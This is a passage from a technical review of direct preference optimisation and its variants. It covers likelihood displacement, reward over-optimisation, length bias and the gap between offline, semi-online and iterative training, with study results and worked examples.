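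The largest part of the study compared 20 losses, including DPO, on the 1.5B model, with five random seeds each. Nineteen comparisons with DPO would probably produce at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold, so Li required a p-value below 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. The table shows six of the 20 losses.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | Difference from DPO, in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
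| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5% | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% | – | – |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | under 0.0001 |

No variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that developers can safely use ordinary DPO and would gain more from a larger model or better data than from a new loss.

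SimPO's ranking changed with model size. The table gives GSM8K accuracy from the study's main comparison, which also included online methods. The first four columns count only answers in the required format, while the last column accepts answers in any format.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, any format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
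| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

SimPO was the worst of these methods at the three smaller sizes and the best at 7B. But under the flexible scoring rule, which counts answers in any format, DPO comes first at 7B and SimPO fourth, so SimPO's lead came from formatting rather than from solving more problems. The 3B results also depend heavily on format, since the untrained 3B model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the flexible one.

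### How far can the results be trusted?

The finding that no variant beat DPO doesn't show that the methods are equally good. Li states that five seeds were enough to detect differences of about one point, yet ORPO's lead of 4.1 points missed the threshold. The study can therefore rule out very large improvements at this size more confidently than moderate ones.

A software fault also made the seeds less useful. The data shuffler did not use the seed, so many supposedly separate runs processed the same data in the same order. Of the 20 variants, 12 each had an identical final loss across all five seeds. Their reported accuracies still differed, so it is unclear how independent these runs were.

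Li fixed the fault and retrained five methods on the 1.5B model with three seeds each. The ranking stayed the same, although DPO fell from 51.2% to 49.1% and SimPO from 43.4% to 38.7%. This supports the main comparison at 1.5B, but the new runs didn't cover all 20 variants.

There is much less evidence at 7B. The study lists ten offline runs at that size, covering five methods with two seeds each, all using LoRA. SFT, DPO and SimPO showed no variation between seeds, as one would expect if the fault had repeated each run. Li attributed the change in ranking to model size because LoRA and full fine-tuning gave similar results at 3B, but there were no 7B runs with full fine-tuning to confirm this.

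#### SimPO's settings

The result for SimPO may reflect its settings more than its loss. Li reports using each variant's published defaults without tuning, but lists a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 for SimPO. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of about 0.5 to 1.5. A $\beta$ of 0.1 is normal for DPO, but in SimPO $\beta$ multiplies a per-token average instead of a sum over the whole response.

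The margin requires the chosen response's average log-probability to exceed the rejected one's by $\gamma/\beta$. This lead is 0.2 to 0.75 with the recommended settings and 5 with Li's. A lead of 5 means a typical token in the chosen response has to be about 150 times as likely as one in the rejected response, and few pairs of fluent answers could differ that much.

SimPO normally reduces the weight of a pair once the policy has learned it. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the weight hardly changes:

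| Chosen response's lead per token | Weight with β = 2, γ = 1 | Weight with β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.57 |

Training therefore keeps pushing rejected responses down long after the policy has learned to avoid them. This could explain SimPO's poor results on the smaller models, although only a rerun with the recommended settings could confirm it. SimPO apparently got the top score at 7B without the recommended settings too, so that result isn't a fair test of the method either.

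#### Mathematics and other tasks

All the training data were maths problems with a correct answer, so the study can't show which method best learns people's preferences about advice or writing. Even in maths, the large differences were limited to problems like those used in training. At 1.5B parameters, five methods trained on GSM8K differed by 19.3 points on its test problems but by only 0.5 points on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. They also differed by about 0.5 points on average across three tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

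The two comparisons have different weaknesses. Meng and colleagues tuned every method but mostly measured chat, while Li tuned none of the variants and measured maths. Neither study found that IPO or KTO reliably beats DPO. ORPO did well on maths in both studies but poorly on chat. A developer who already has preference pairs and enough memory for DPO has little reason to switch without testing the alternative on the intended task. KTO is the natural choice when responses are rated individually as good or bad.

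### Adding ratings to the rankings

Another way to improve on DPO is to use data on how much better the chosen response is. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add the rating gap, which is the chosen response's rating minus the rejected one's. Their main method, ratings DPO (RDPO), uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RDPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\Delta - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,g\right),$$

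where $g$ is the rating gap and a smaller $\beta_1$ puts more trust in the ratings. The loss asks for a wider margin on pairs with a larger gap. Suppose two pairs both have a DPO margin of 0.3, with rating gaps of 1 and 4, and $\beta$ and $\beta_1$ are both 0.1. DPO gives each pair a weight of 0.43. RDPO gives them weights of 0.67 and 0.98, so the policy learns more from the pair with the clearer difference.

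Ratings are most informative when one response is much better than the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the worse response is preferred about once in 150 comparisons when the reward difference is 5, and about once in 22,000 when it is 10. Telling these cases apart would take a very large number of preference labels, but a single accurate rating gap is enough. Viano and colleagues proved that accurate ratings can therefore greatly reduce the amount of data needed.

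RDPO needs a rating gap for every pair. The experiments used UltraFeedback, whose ratings came from GPT-4. A developer whose LLM judge already scores each response has these gaps, but one who only asked people to choose between responses must collect them separately. A second version, ML-RDPO, adds a separate penalty when the policy's margin differs from the rating gap, and can skip that penalty when a rating is missing. It still did better than DPO when only half the data had ratings.

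Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two chat benchmarks, RDPO ranked first in three of the six tests and second or third in the others. On average, it beat DPO, IPO and SimPO. The researchers tried five values of $\beta_1$ on one of the models but used standard settings for most of the competing methods, which may account for some of the lead.

Wrong ratings can cancel the benefit if the developer trusts them too much. When the researchers swapped the two responses' ratings in up to 30% of the pairs, RDPO quickly got worse with $\beta_1$ at 1/40 but barely changed with $\beta_1$ at 1/10.

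## How does offline preference training fail?

A policy can get worse even as its DPO loss falls, because the loss constrains only the gap between two responses and a fixed dataset covers very few of the responses the policy might write. RLHF with a separate reward model largely avoids the first problem and partly protects against the second. Over-optimisation, length bias and wrong labels affect both approaches, but they are harder to catch in offline training because the developer has no separate scorer to test before the policy learns from the data.

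### The chosen response can become less likely

DPO's loss falls when the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both lose probability. Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-probabilities from the earlier worked example change as follows.

| Response | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, policy | Change | Change × β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −42 | −44 | −2 | −0.2 |
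| Rejected | −44 | −54 | −10 | −1.0 |

The margin is −0.2 − (−1.0) = 0.8, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.371. This is lower than the 0.554 in the earlier example, where the chosen response became more likely, even though the policy now writes the chosen response about a seventh as often as the reference model does. Probabilities add up to 1, so other responses must have become more likely, and the loss doesn't depend on which ones.

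Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It does little harm if the probability moves to responses with a similar meaning, but the probability can also move to responses with the opposite meaning. They showed this with DPO training runs that each used a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and one-word answers. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

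| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% to 3% | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% to 39% | Variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% to 1% | A variant of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% to 44% | Variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

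When the chosen and rejected answers were similar, DPO made answers with the opposite meaning more likely. A language model has a vector for each token, and a DPO update moves the model's internal state towards the chosen token's vector and away from the rejected one's. Whatever the two vectors share cancels out. As a simplified example, suppose the first number in each vector stands for negation and the second for informality. If the chosen answer "No" is (2, 1) and the rejected answer "Never" is (2, −1), the difference is (0, 2), so the update doesn't push towards negation. The score of "Yes", at (−2, 1.5), then rises by 2 × 1.5 = 3, while the score of "No" rises by only 2 × 1 = 2.

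Similar internal representations cause the same trouble in longer responses. Razin and colleagues measure the similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score,

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \lVert H_c\rVert^2,$$

where $H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of the hidden vectors that the model computes across the chosen and rejected responses. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback. The higher a group's scores, the more its chosen responses lost, and in the groups with low scores the chosen responses became more likely. The number of edits separating the two texts, an earlier suspect, did not predict displacement.

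Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses to unsafe requests, and a judge model marked refusals as preferable. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. DPO training on these pairs was meant only to make the models refuse, but it lowered Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%.

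This failure comes from applying the pairwise loss directly to the policy. An ordinary reward model can lower both responses' scores without harm, because reinforcement learning still favours the higher-scoring one.

### Keeping the chosen response likely

DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty if the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

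$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\Delta - \beta\lambda\max\left(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}\right)\right).$$

With λ at 5, the fall of 2 in the example subtracts 0.1 × 5 × 2 = 1.0 from the value inside σ, which drops from 0.8 to −0.2. The loss rises to 0.798, which is worse than at the start of training. The policy can still reach a loss of 0.371 by leaving the chosen response at −42 and lowering the rejected one to −52. But DPOP doesn't control where the rejected response's probability goes. In Li's comparison of 20 losses, DPOP was not significantly better than DPO.

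Developers can also add ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses to the DPO loss. In the refusal experiment, this prevented the drop in refusal rates, but filtering the data raised them further. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. These pairs tended to compare a refusal with a response that complied. The filter discards most of the labels the developer has paid for, and the problem returned when the researchers kept more than about 15% of the pairs.

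Some loss of probability is normal. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses, which therefore resemble its own samples. For such samples, the average change in log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

which starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, policies improved at first while their chosen responses became less likely, and only got worse later. A developer who sees the log-probability fall should therefore read some of the policy's new responses before deciding that training has failed.

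Newer models have the same problem. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained base models from eight families on safety preferences. DPO made the models much harder to misuse, but they also refused more harmless requests and gave worse answers. So did SafeDPO, a variant that also uses labels for whether each response is safe. The chosen responses became markedly less likely under both methods in the run they tracked, which used Gemma-2. Their alternative, Suan, ties both responses to the reference model:

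$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Suan}} = -\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)} + \tau\right) + \beta\sum_{y\in\{y_c,\,y_r\}}\log\cosh\left(\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right).$$

The second term grows when either response becomes more or less likely than under the reference model. With τ at 1, the first term gives the pair at −44 and −54 a weight of only about 0.00002, so the second term pulls both responses back towards their starting probabilities. DPO would give the same pair a weight of 0.31 and keep widening the gap. Suan came close to DPO's safety with fewer needless refusals, but Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned Suan's settings and used published defaults for the other methods, which probably exaggerates its lead.

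### Responses that nobody rated

As an earlier example showed, a policy can minimise the DPO loss for a single label while favouring an answer that nobody rated. This can also happen with contradictory labels. Suppose one label ranks answer 1 above answer 2, another ranks them the other way round, and nobody has rated answer 3. If the reference model gives the first two answers equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives them equal probability. The policy can therefore minimise the loss by giving them 50% each, or by giving both almost no probability and choosing answer 3 nearly every time.

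*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* also tested this with a small network that generated short sequences of actions. The researchers fine-tuned it on one chosen sequence, then trained it on a single preference pair with DPO, IPO or SLiC. All three methods made both sequences in the pair less likely and gave substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

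The KL penalty in online RLHF discourages such shifts because it applies to the responses the policy currently writes. DPO also has a built-in restraint, but Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why it weakens during training. When Δ is small, the loss for one pair is approximately

$$\log 2 - \frac{\beta\Delta}{2} + \frac{\beta^2\Delta^2}{8}.$$

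The middle term favours a wider gap, and the last term discourages large changes from the reference model. The last term would act like a KL penalty if the pairs were fresh samples from the policy, but offline pairs are stored texts, so it restrains only the kinds of response already in the dataset. A response that the policy has started to produce since the dataset was collected doesn't appear in the loss, however likely it becomes.

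In a test with four possible answers, Nguyen and colleagues compared the gradient of the last term with that of a true KL penalty. The two gradients pointed in nearly the same direction when β was high and the policy stayed close to the reference model. As β fell, they diverged and eventually pointed in partly opposite directions.

Their remedy multiplies each pair's loss by an importance weight, which they cap to prevent a few pairs from dominating:

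$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}.$$

This gives more influence to pairs that the current policy might still write. In the displacement example, $w$ is $e^{-2} \times e^{-10}$, or about 0.000006, so the pair has practically no effect on training. As the policy drifts, this happens to more pairs, and training slows to a stop. The weights add little computation, but judging whether the policy's new responses are any good still requires new labels on those responses.

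### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO policies show the same rise and fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured with explicit reward models. The 2024 scaling-law experiments trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. At low values of β, which restrain the policy only weakly, most of the 6.9B runs peaked in quality within the first quarter of one pass through the data.

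The 1B models over-optimised almost immediately. IPO limited the drift best, as expected from its finite target, and the 6.9B policies trained with it showed little or no decline.

Among models of the same size, the win rate did not track either the loss in the training logs or the share of pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly. A developer therefore has to save several checkpoints and evaluate responses from each. This usually requires people or an LLM judge, even though the training itself does not.

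Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern with a newer 3B Llama model and a gold reward model in place of people. With β at 0.01, DPO and most of the existing remedies peaked after 30–40% of the data, while the importance-weighted version kept improving or levelled off. They also tested the methods on dialogue and general instructions, with β at 0.05 and one pass through the data. In the table, "HH" is Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue dataset, whose chosen responses were the baseline for the policies.

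| Method | HH win rate, GPT-4 | HH win rate, reward model | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 81.8% | 5.8% |
| DPO with a fine-tuning term | 66.5% | 81.5% | 5.8% |
| DPO with a length penalty | 58.0% | 83.9% | 3.7% |
| χPO, which restrains drift more strongly | 67.2% | 81.3% | 6.9% |
| DPO with importance weights | 74.0% | 84.6% | 6.3% |

Importance weights gave the best dialogue results, but they were only about three points better than DPO. χPO did better on AlpacaEval 2. The length penalty scored second-highest with the reward model and lowest with GPT-4, so which remedy appears to work depends on the evaluator.

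A larger β is a simpler precaution. In the *Suan* experiments, the quality of Llama-3.1's answers collapsed after DPO training with a β of 0.01. The collapse also made the safety test uninformative, because a model that can't write a usable answer can't give much harmful help.

### Can the implicit reward recognise a good answer in new words?

DPO's implicit reward depends more on exact wording than an ordinary reward model does. Razin and colleagues (2025) wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained both kinds of reward to score agreement higher. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward models were still 100% accurate, while the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time.

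Training made the implicit rewards rank the paraphrases backwards more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. Tokens compete for probability at each position, so making "agree" more likely after "I" can make "concur" less likely. Likewise, lowering the probability of one phrase for disagreement can raise that of another.

The difference was smaller on real data. The table shows average accuracy for six language models trained on UltraFeedback.

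| Test responses | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit reward did better on maths and code. But when the researchers trained both kinds of reward on one maths dataset and tested them on another, the ordinary reward models scored 98.8% and the implicit rewards 51.5%, barely better than chance.

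This weakness is specific to methods that use the policy's own probabilities as the reward. It may help explain why DPO sometimes trains worse policies than RLHF. But these experiments measured how well the rewards ranked existing responses, which the summarisation runs showed is weak evidence about the responses the policy writes itself.

### Length bias, wrong labels and poor responses

DPO adds up log-probability changes over every token, so the same change per token has more effect on a long response. Suppose a chosen response has 400 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training raises every token's log-probability by 0.02. The total log-probability rises by 8 for the chosen response and by 2 for the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.6, although the policy hasn't learned anything about which response is better. If most chosen responses in the dataset are longer, the policy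 can lower its loss by favouring longer responses.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that DPO is biased towards length even apart from the data. They show that the loss is more sensitive to the probability of the less likely response, which is usually the longer one. This isn't conclusive, because DPO's gradient pushes the log-probabilities of both responses with equal strength. Their correction, LD-DPO, addresses the imbalance either way. It gives full weight to the longer response's tokens up to the length of the shorter response, and a weight of α to the rest:

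$$\log\hat\pi(y\mid x) = \sum_{i\le \ell}\log p_i + \alpha\sum_{i>\ell}\log p_i.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ and $\ell$ is the shorter length. With α at 0.5, the 400-token response in the example gains 2 + 3 = 5 instead of 8, and the margin halves to 0.3. Liu and colleagues tested the method on three models, each in a base and a chat version. Responses were 10–40% shorter than with DPO and scored better on chat benchmarks. A very low α would discard useful detail near the end of a long answer, so α needs tuning.

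Correcting for length doesn't prevent over-optimisation. In the scaling-law experiments, policies trained with a length penalty still got worse as they moved away from the reference model. Smaller models relied more on length than larger ones, which suggests that models with little capacity learn the simplest pattern in the labels first.

Wrong labels do more damage once the policy has learned the right pattern. Suppose it has reached a margin of 3 on a certain kind of pair. A pair with the labels swapped then has a margin of −3 and gets about 20 times the weight of a correctly labelled one. If about 5% of the labels are wrong, they cancel the combined effect of the other 95%. The policy may also memorise individual errors.

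Ordinary reward models use the same loss as DPO and learn from the same wrong labels and length bias. But the developer can test a reward model before training the policy against it, for example on pairs that differ only in length, and then adjust its scores. In *RLTHF*, Xu and colleagues used a reward model this way to find labels that people should check. With DPO, the first scorer the developer can test is the policy itself, after it has learned the mistakes.

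DPO can fail even with correct labels if both responses in a pair are poor. The chosen response may be worse than what the policy already writes, but DPO still trains the policy to make it more likely relative to the rejected one. A reward model trained on the same comparison can still give a higher score to a better response outside the pair. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, found that low-quality responses harmed DPO more than RLHF.

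The filter runs before each pass through the data. The policy generates a new response to every prompt, and a reward model scores it alongside the chosen response. If the new response scores higher, say 1.8 against 1.2, the filter discards the pair. Filtering improved the trained policies, although the largest had only 2.8 billion parameters. The reward model only decides which pairs to keep, so the policy has less opportunity to exploit its mistakes than in RLHF. But the developer has to train a reward model and generate new responses, two steps that DPO was meant to avoid.

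## How much is lost by training offline?

A policy trained on stored responses usually ends up worse than one trained on its own fresh responses. Most of the gap seems to come from the age of the stored responses, not from the DPO loss itself. Developers can close much of the gap by replacing the stored responses from time to time, but the new ones need labels, which again requires a scorer.

### The comparisons of 2024

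DPO matched or beat PPO in the original experiments, but three studies challenged that result a year later. Xu and colleagues showed that DPO can favour answers that nobody rated. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods across many datasets and benchmarks. PPO usually performed somewhat better, but DPO needed less computation, time and engineering.

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a clear advantage for online methods in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). Neither poor coverage nor poor quality in the offline data could explain the gap by itself. Offline training made policies better at telling which of two responses was preferable but worse at writing good ones, while online training had the opposite effect.

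### How often do the responses need refreshing?

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested points along the range from offline to fully online training at Meta. Their system keeps two copies of the policy, one that learns and one that generates responses. After every $s$ updates, it copies the learner's weights to the generator. Training is fully online when $s$ is 1, and offline when the system never copies the weights, because all the responses then come from the starting model.

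If $s$ is 100 and each update uses 64 prompts, for example, the generator can answer 6,400 prompts before it needs new weights. The learner trains on those responses for 100 updates, and by the end, the policy that produced them is 100 updates old. Lanchantin and colleagues call this semi-online training.

Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On maths problems, a program checked the final answers, and each preference pair combined a random correct response with a random incorrect one. On open-ended requests from real ChatGPT users, an 8B reward model called Athene scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed the pair. GRPO used the same program and reward model. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Math500 and NuminaMath, and GPT-4o judged the two chat benchmarks.

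| Method | Weights copied | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 updates | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | Every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
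| GRPO | Every update | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO gained about 6 points on Math500 and online DPO gained about 11. Refreshing the responses every 100 updates closed the whole gap on Math500 and about 90% of it on NuminaMath. The remaining differences in maths between the semi-online and online methods are about as large as the measurement error.

The gap was much wider in chat. Refreshing every 10 updates closed 93% of it on AlpacaEval 2 but only 39% on Arena-Hard, while refreshing every 5 closed 95% on Arena-Hard. That contrast may be partly noise, since an older GPT-4 judge scored the ten-update policy almost the same as the online one on both benchmarks. Refreshing every 100 updates was too unstable for chat. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts in batches of 32, so 100 updates would have meant about three passes over the prompts between refreshes.

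Every run in the table used a scorer, including offline DPO, whose pairs came from the same program or reward model. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of fresh responses but not the benefit of having a scorer. It also suggests that the DPO loss causes little of offline DPO's shortfall, because DPO did about as well as GRPO once its responses were recent.

The gap on chat tasks may be larger than a developer would see in practice. A full run of 1,500 updates passes over the 1,000 prompts about 48 times, whereas offline DPO normally makes one or a few passes over a much larger dataset. Responses also grew longer in the online runs, because Athene gives longer responses higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward and used benchmarks that correct for length, but some of the gain could still come from other traits that both Athene and the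 LLM judges score highly. They also tested only one starting model.

Semi-online training should also be easier to run efficiently. The generator's weights stay the same between copies, so many GPUs can generate and score responses in parallel without waiting for the learner. DPO trains on two responses per prompt, which takes less memory than training on a GRPO group. The paper gives no timings, so the size of the saving is unknown.

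### What can go wrong with fresh responses?

Some online DPO runs diverged suddenly. Lanchantin and colleagues reduced the problem by raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser. If epsilon is tiny, Adam's steps stay roughly the same size even when the gradient is close to zero and mostly noise.

In maths, responses could also become so short that accuracy fell. The starting model's shorter answers were more often correct, so the policy learned to write less and eventually wrote too little. Updating the reference model together with the generator, instead of keeping it frozen, prevented this. The policy's word choices also became much less varied in the online maths runs, and a term that rewards variety didn't reliably fix this.

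In the maths runs, the chosen responses did not become much less likely when training used fresh pairs, so fresh pairs seemed to avoid one of offline DPO's failures. Adding ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses brought no benefit.

Training against the reward model damaged other abilities. After online DPO on chat alone, accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. The next table shows the results of combining the two kinds of training.

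| Online DPO training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maths only | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 |
| Chat, then maths | 54.7 | 71.9 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 |

Training on chat after maths erased all of the policy's gains in maths, while training on chat first kept most of the gains in both. A developer who moves from offline DPO to online training against a reward model therefore needs to test abilities that the reward model doesn't measure.

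### A gap that disappears on other problems

Li's controlled study, which found no DPO variant better than DPO itself, also included online training with GRPO. This needed no reward model because a program checked the GSM8K answers. The table shows the cost and accuracy of the version of GRPO that worked best.

| Model and method | Time | GPU-hours | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, DPO | 4 min | 0.07 | 34.0% | – |
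| 0.5B, GRPO | 183 min | 6.1 | 32.5% | – |
| 1.5B, DPO | 20 min | 0.33 | 49.1% | 26.5% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 84 min | 2.8 | 58.0% | 26.6% |

On the 0.5B model, GRPO took 46 times as long as DPO, on twice as many GPUs, and still scored below the best offline methods. The set-up probably explains part of the difference in time, because GRPO took less than half as long on the larger model. Both runs were also cheap. At Li's price of $3 per GPU-hour, GRPO cost about $18 and DPO about 20 cents.

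At 1.5B parameters, GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points but used about eight times as many GPU-hours. Li suggests that the larger model generated enough correct answers to learn from. However, supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions, the best offline method, reached 54.4%, only 3.6 points behind GRPO.

GRPO's lead over DPO shrank to less than a tenth of a point on MATH. Fine-tuning scored slightly higher than either, at 27.0%. Li attributes much of the difference on GSM8K to how well the policies followed the required answer format. The Meta experiments used a wide range of competition and textbook problems for training, and the online advantage did carry over to Math500. Narrow training data may therefore explain why Li's policies gained so little elsewhere.

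The choice of online algorithm mattered more than the choice of DPO variant. On the 0.5B model, a version of GRPO that weights whole responses instead of tokens barely improved on the untrained model, and training with another version resulted in an accuracy of 0.15%. Li ran no online training on the 3B and 7B models, so the study doesn't show whether the gap grows with model size.

### Iterative DPO and self-rewarding training

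Iterative DPO regenerates the training responses in a few large rounds, typically three. In each round, the current policy writes several responses to every prompt, a scorer picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains the policy on those pairs. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) classifies it as an on-policy method, although within each round the policy changes while the responses stay fixed.

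The scorer can be a reward model, a judge or the policy itself. In self-rewarding training, the policy grades its own responses with an LLM-judge prompt and is then trained with DPO on the resulting pairs. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) ran three rounds of this on Llama 2 70B. The final model scored above Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, and it also got better at judging responses.

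Having the policy grade its own answers saves the memory a second model would need, but the judging still has to be done, and the grades can be wrong in the same ways as the answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* notes that if the policy improves faster than its judging, the grades stop distinguishing between responses and the policy starts to exploit them. In a method called Meta-Rewarding, the model also grades its own judgements and trains on those grades.

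How well self-rewarding works also depends on the subject. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier versions did poorly in mathematics. In its method, the model judges individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers.

A simplified version shows what a model can and can't learn from itself. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses training in which a response's reward is its log-probability under the current policy, $\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$, and the current policy is also the reference model. Putting both into the formula for the best policy under the RLHF objective gives

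$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\log\pi_t(y\mid x)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

With β at 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the policy gives three answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. After one round they are 78%, 20% and 2%, and after two rounds 94%, 6% and under 0.1%. Each round makes the most probable answer more probable, whether or not it is right. A judge prompt can do better, because a model may recognise an error that it tends to make, but nothing outside the model checks the verdict.

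### Does the advantage come from fresh responses or from the scorer?

Iterative DPO can beat offline DPO even when both start from the same labels. This is puzzling because a preference model trained on a dataset can't contain information about people's preferences that the dataset lacks. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) argues that a separate model extracts the information better.

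The researchers trained 2.8B Pythia policies on about 4,700 dialogue prompts, with a 7B gold reward model in place of people. The separate preference model started from the same fine-tuned Pythia model as the policy and learned from the same labels. It estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than DPO's implicit reward and was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses. When the researchers randomly flipped the training labels, the implicit reward memorised them completely, while the separate model stayed at chance.

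Their method, DP3O, uses the separate model without generating any new responses. The preference model first estimates the probability $\hat p$ that the chosen response in each stored pair is really better. DPO then trains towards a mixture of this estimate and the original label:

$$t = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DP3O}} = -\,t\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - (1-t)\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

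As before, $\beta\Delta$ is the DPO margin. If $\hat p$ is 70% and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the target $t$ is 85%, and the loss is lowest at a margin of $\log(0.85/0.15)$, or 1.73. When $\alpha$ is 1, the method is ordinary DPO. At lower values, it stops widening the margin sooner for slight preferences than for strong ones, and it doesn't need several labels per pair.

The table gives the average of two win rates, one against the starting model's responses and one against the dataset's chosen responses, both according to the gold reward model. The last two columns give the same average after the researchers swapped some of the labels at random.

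| Method | Training time | Correct labels | 30% swapped | 45% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.92 h | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | 1.55 h | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 2.67 h | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

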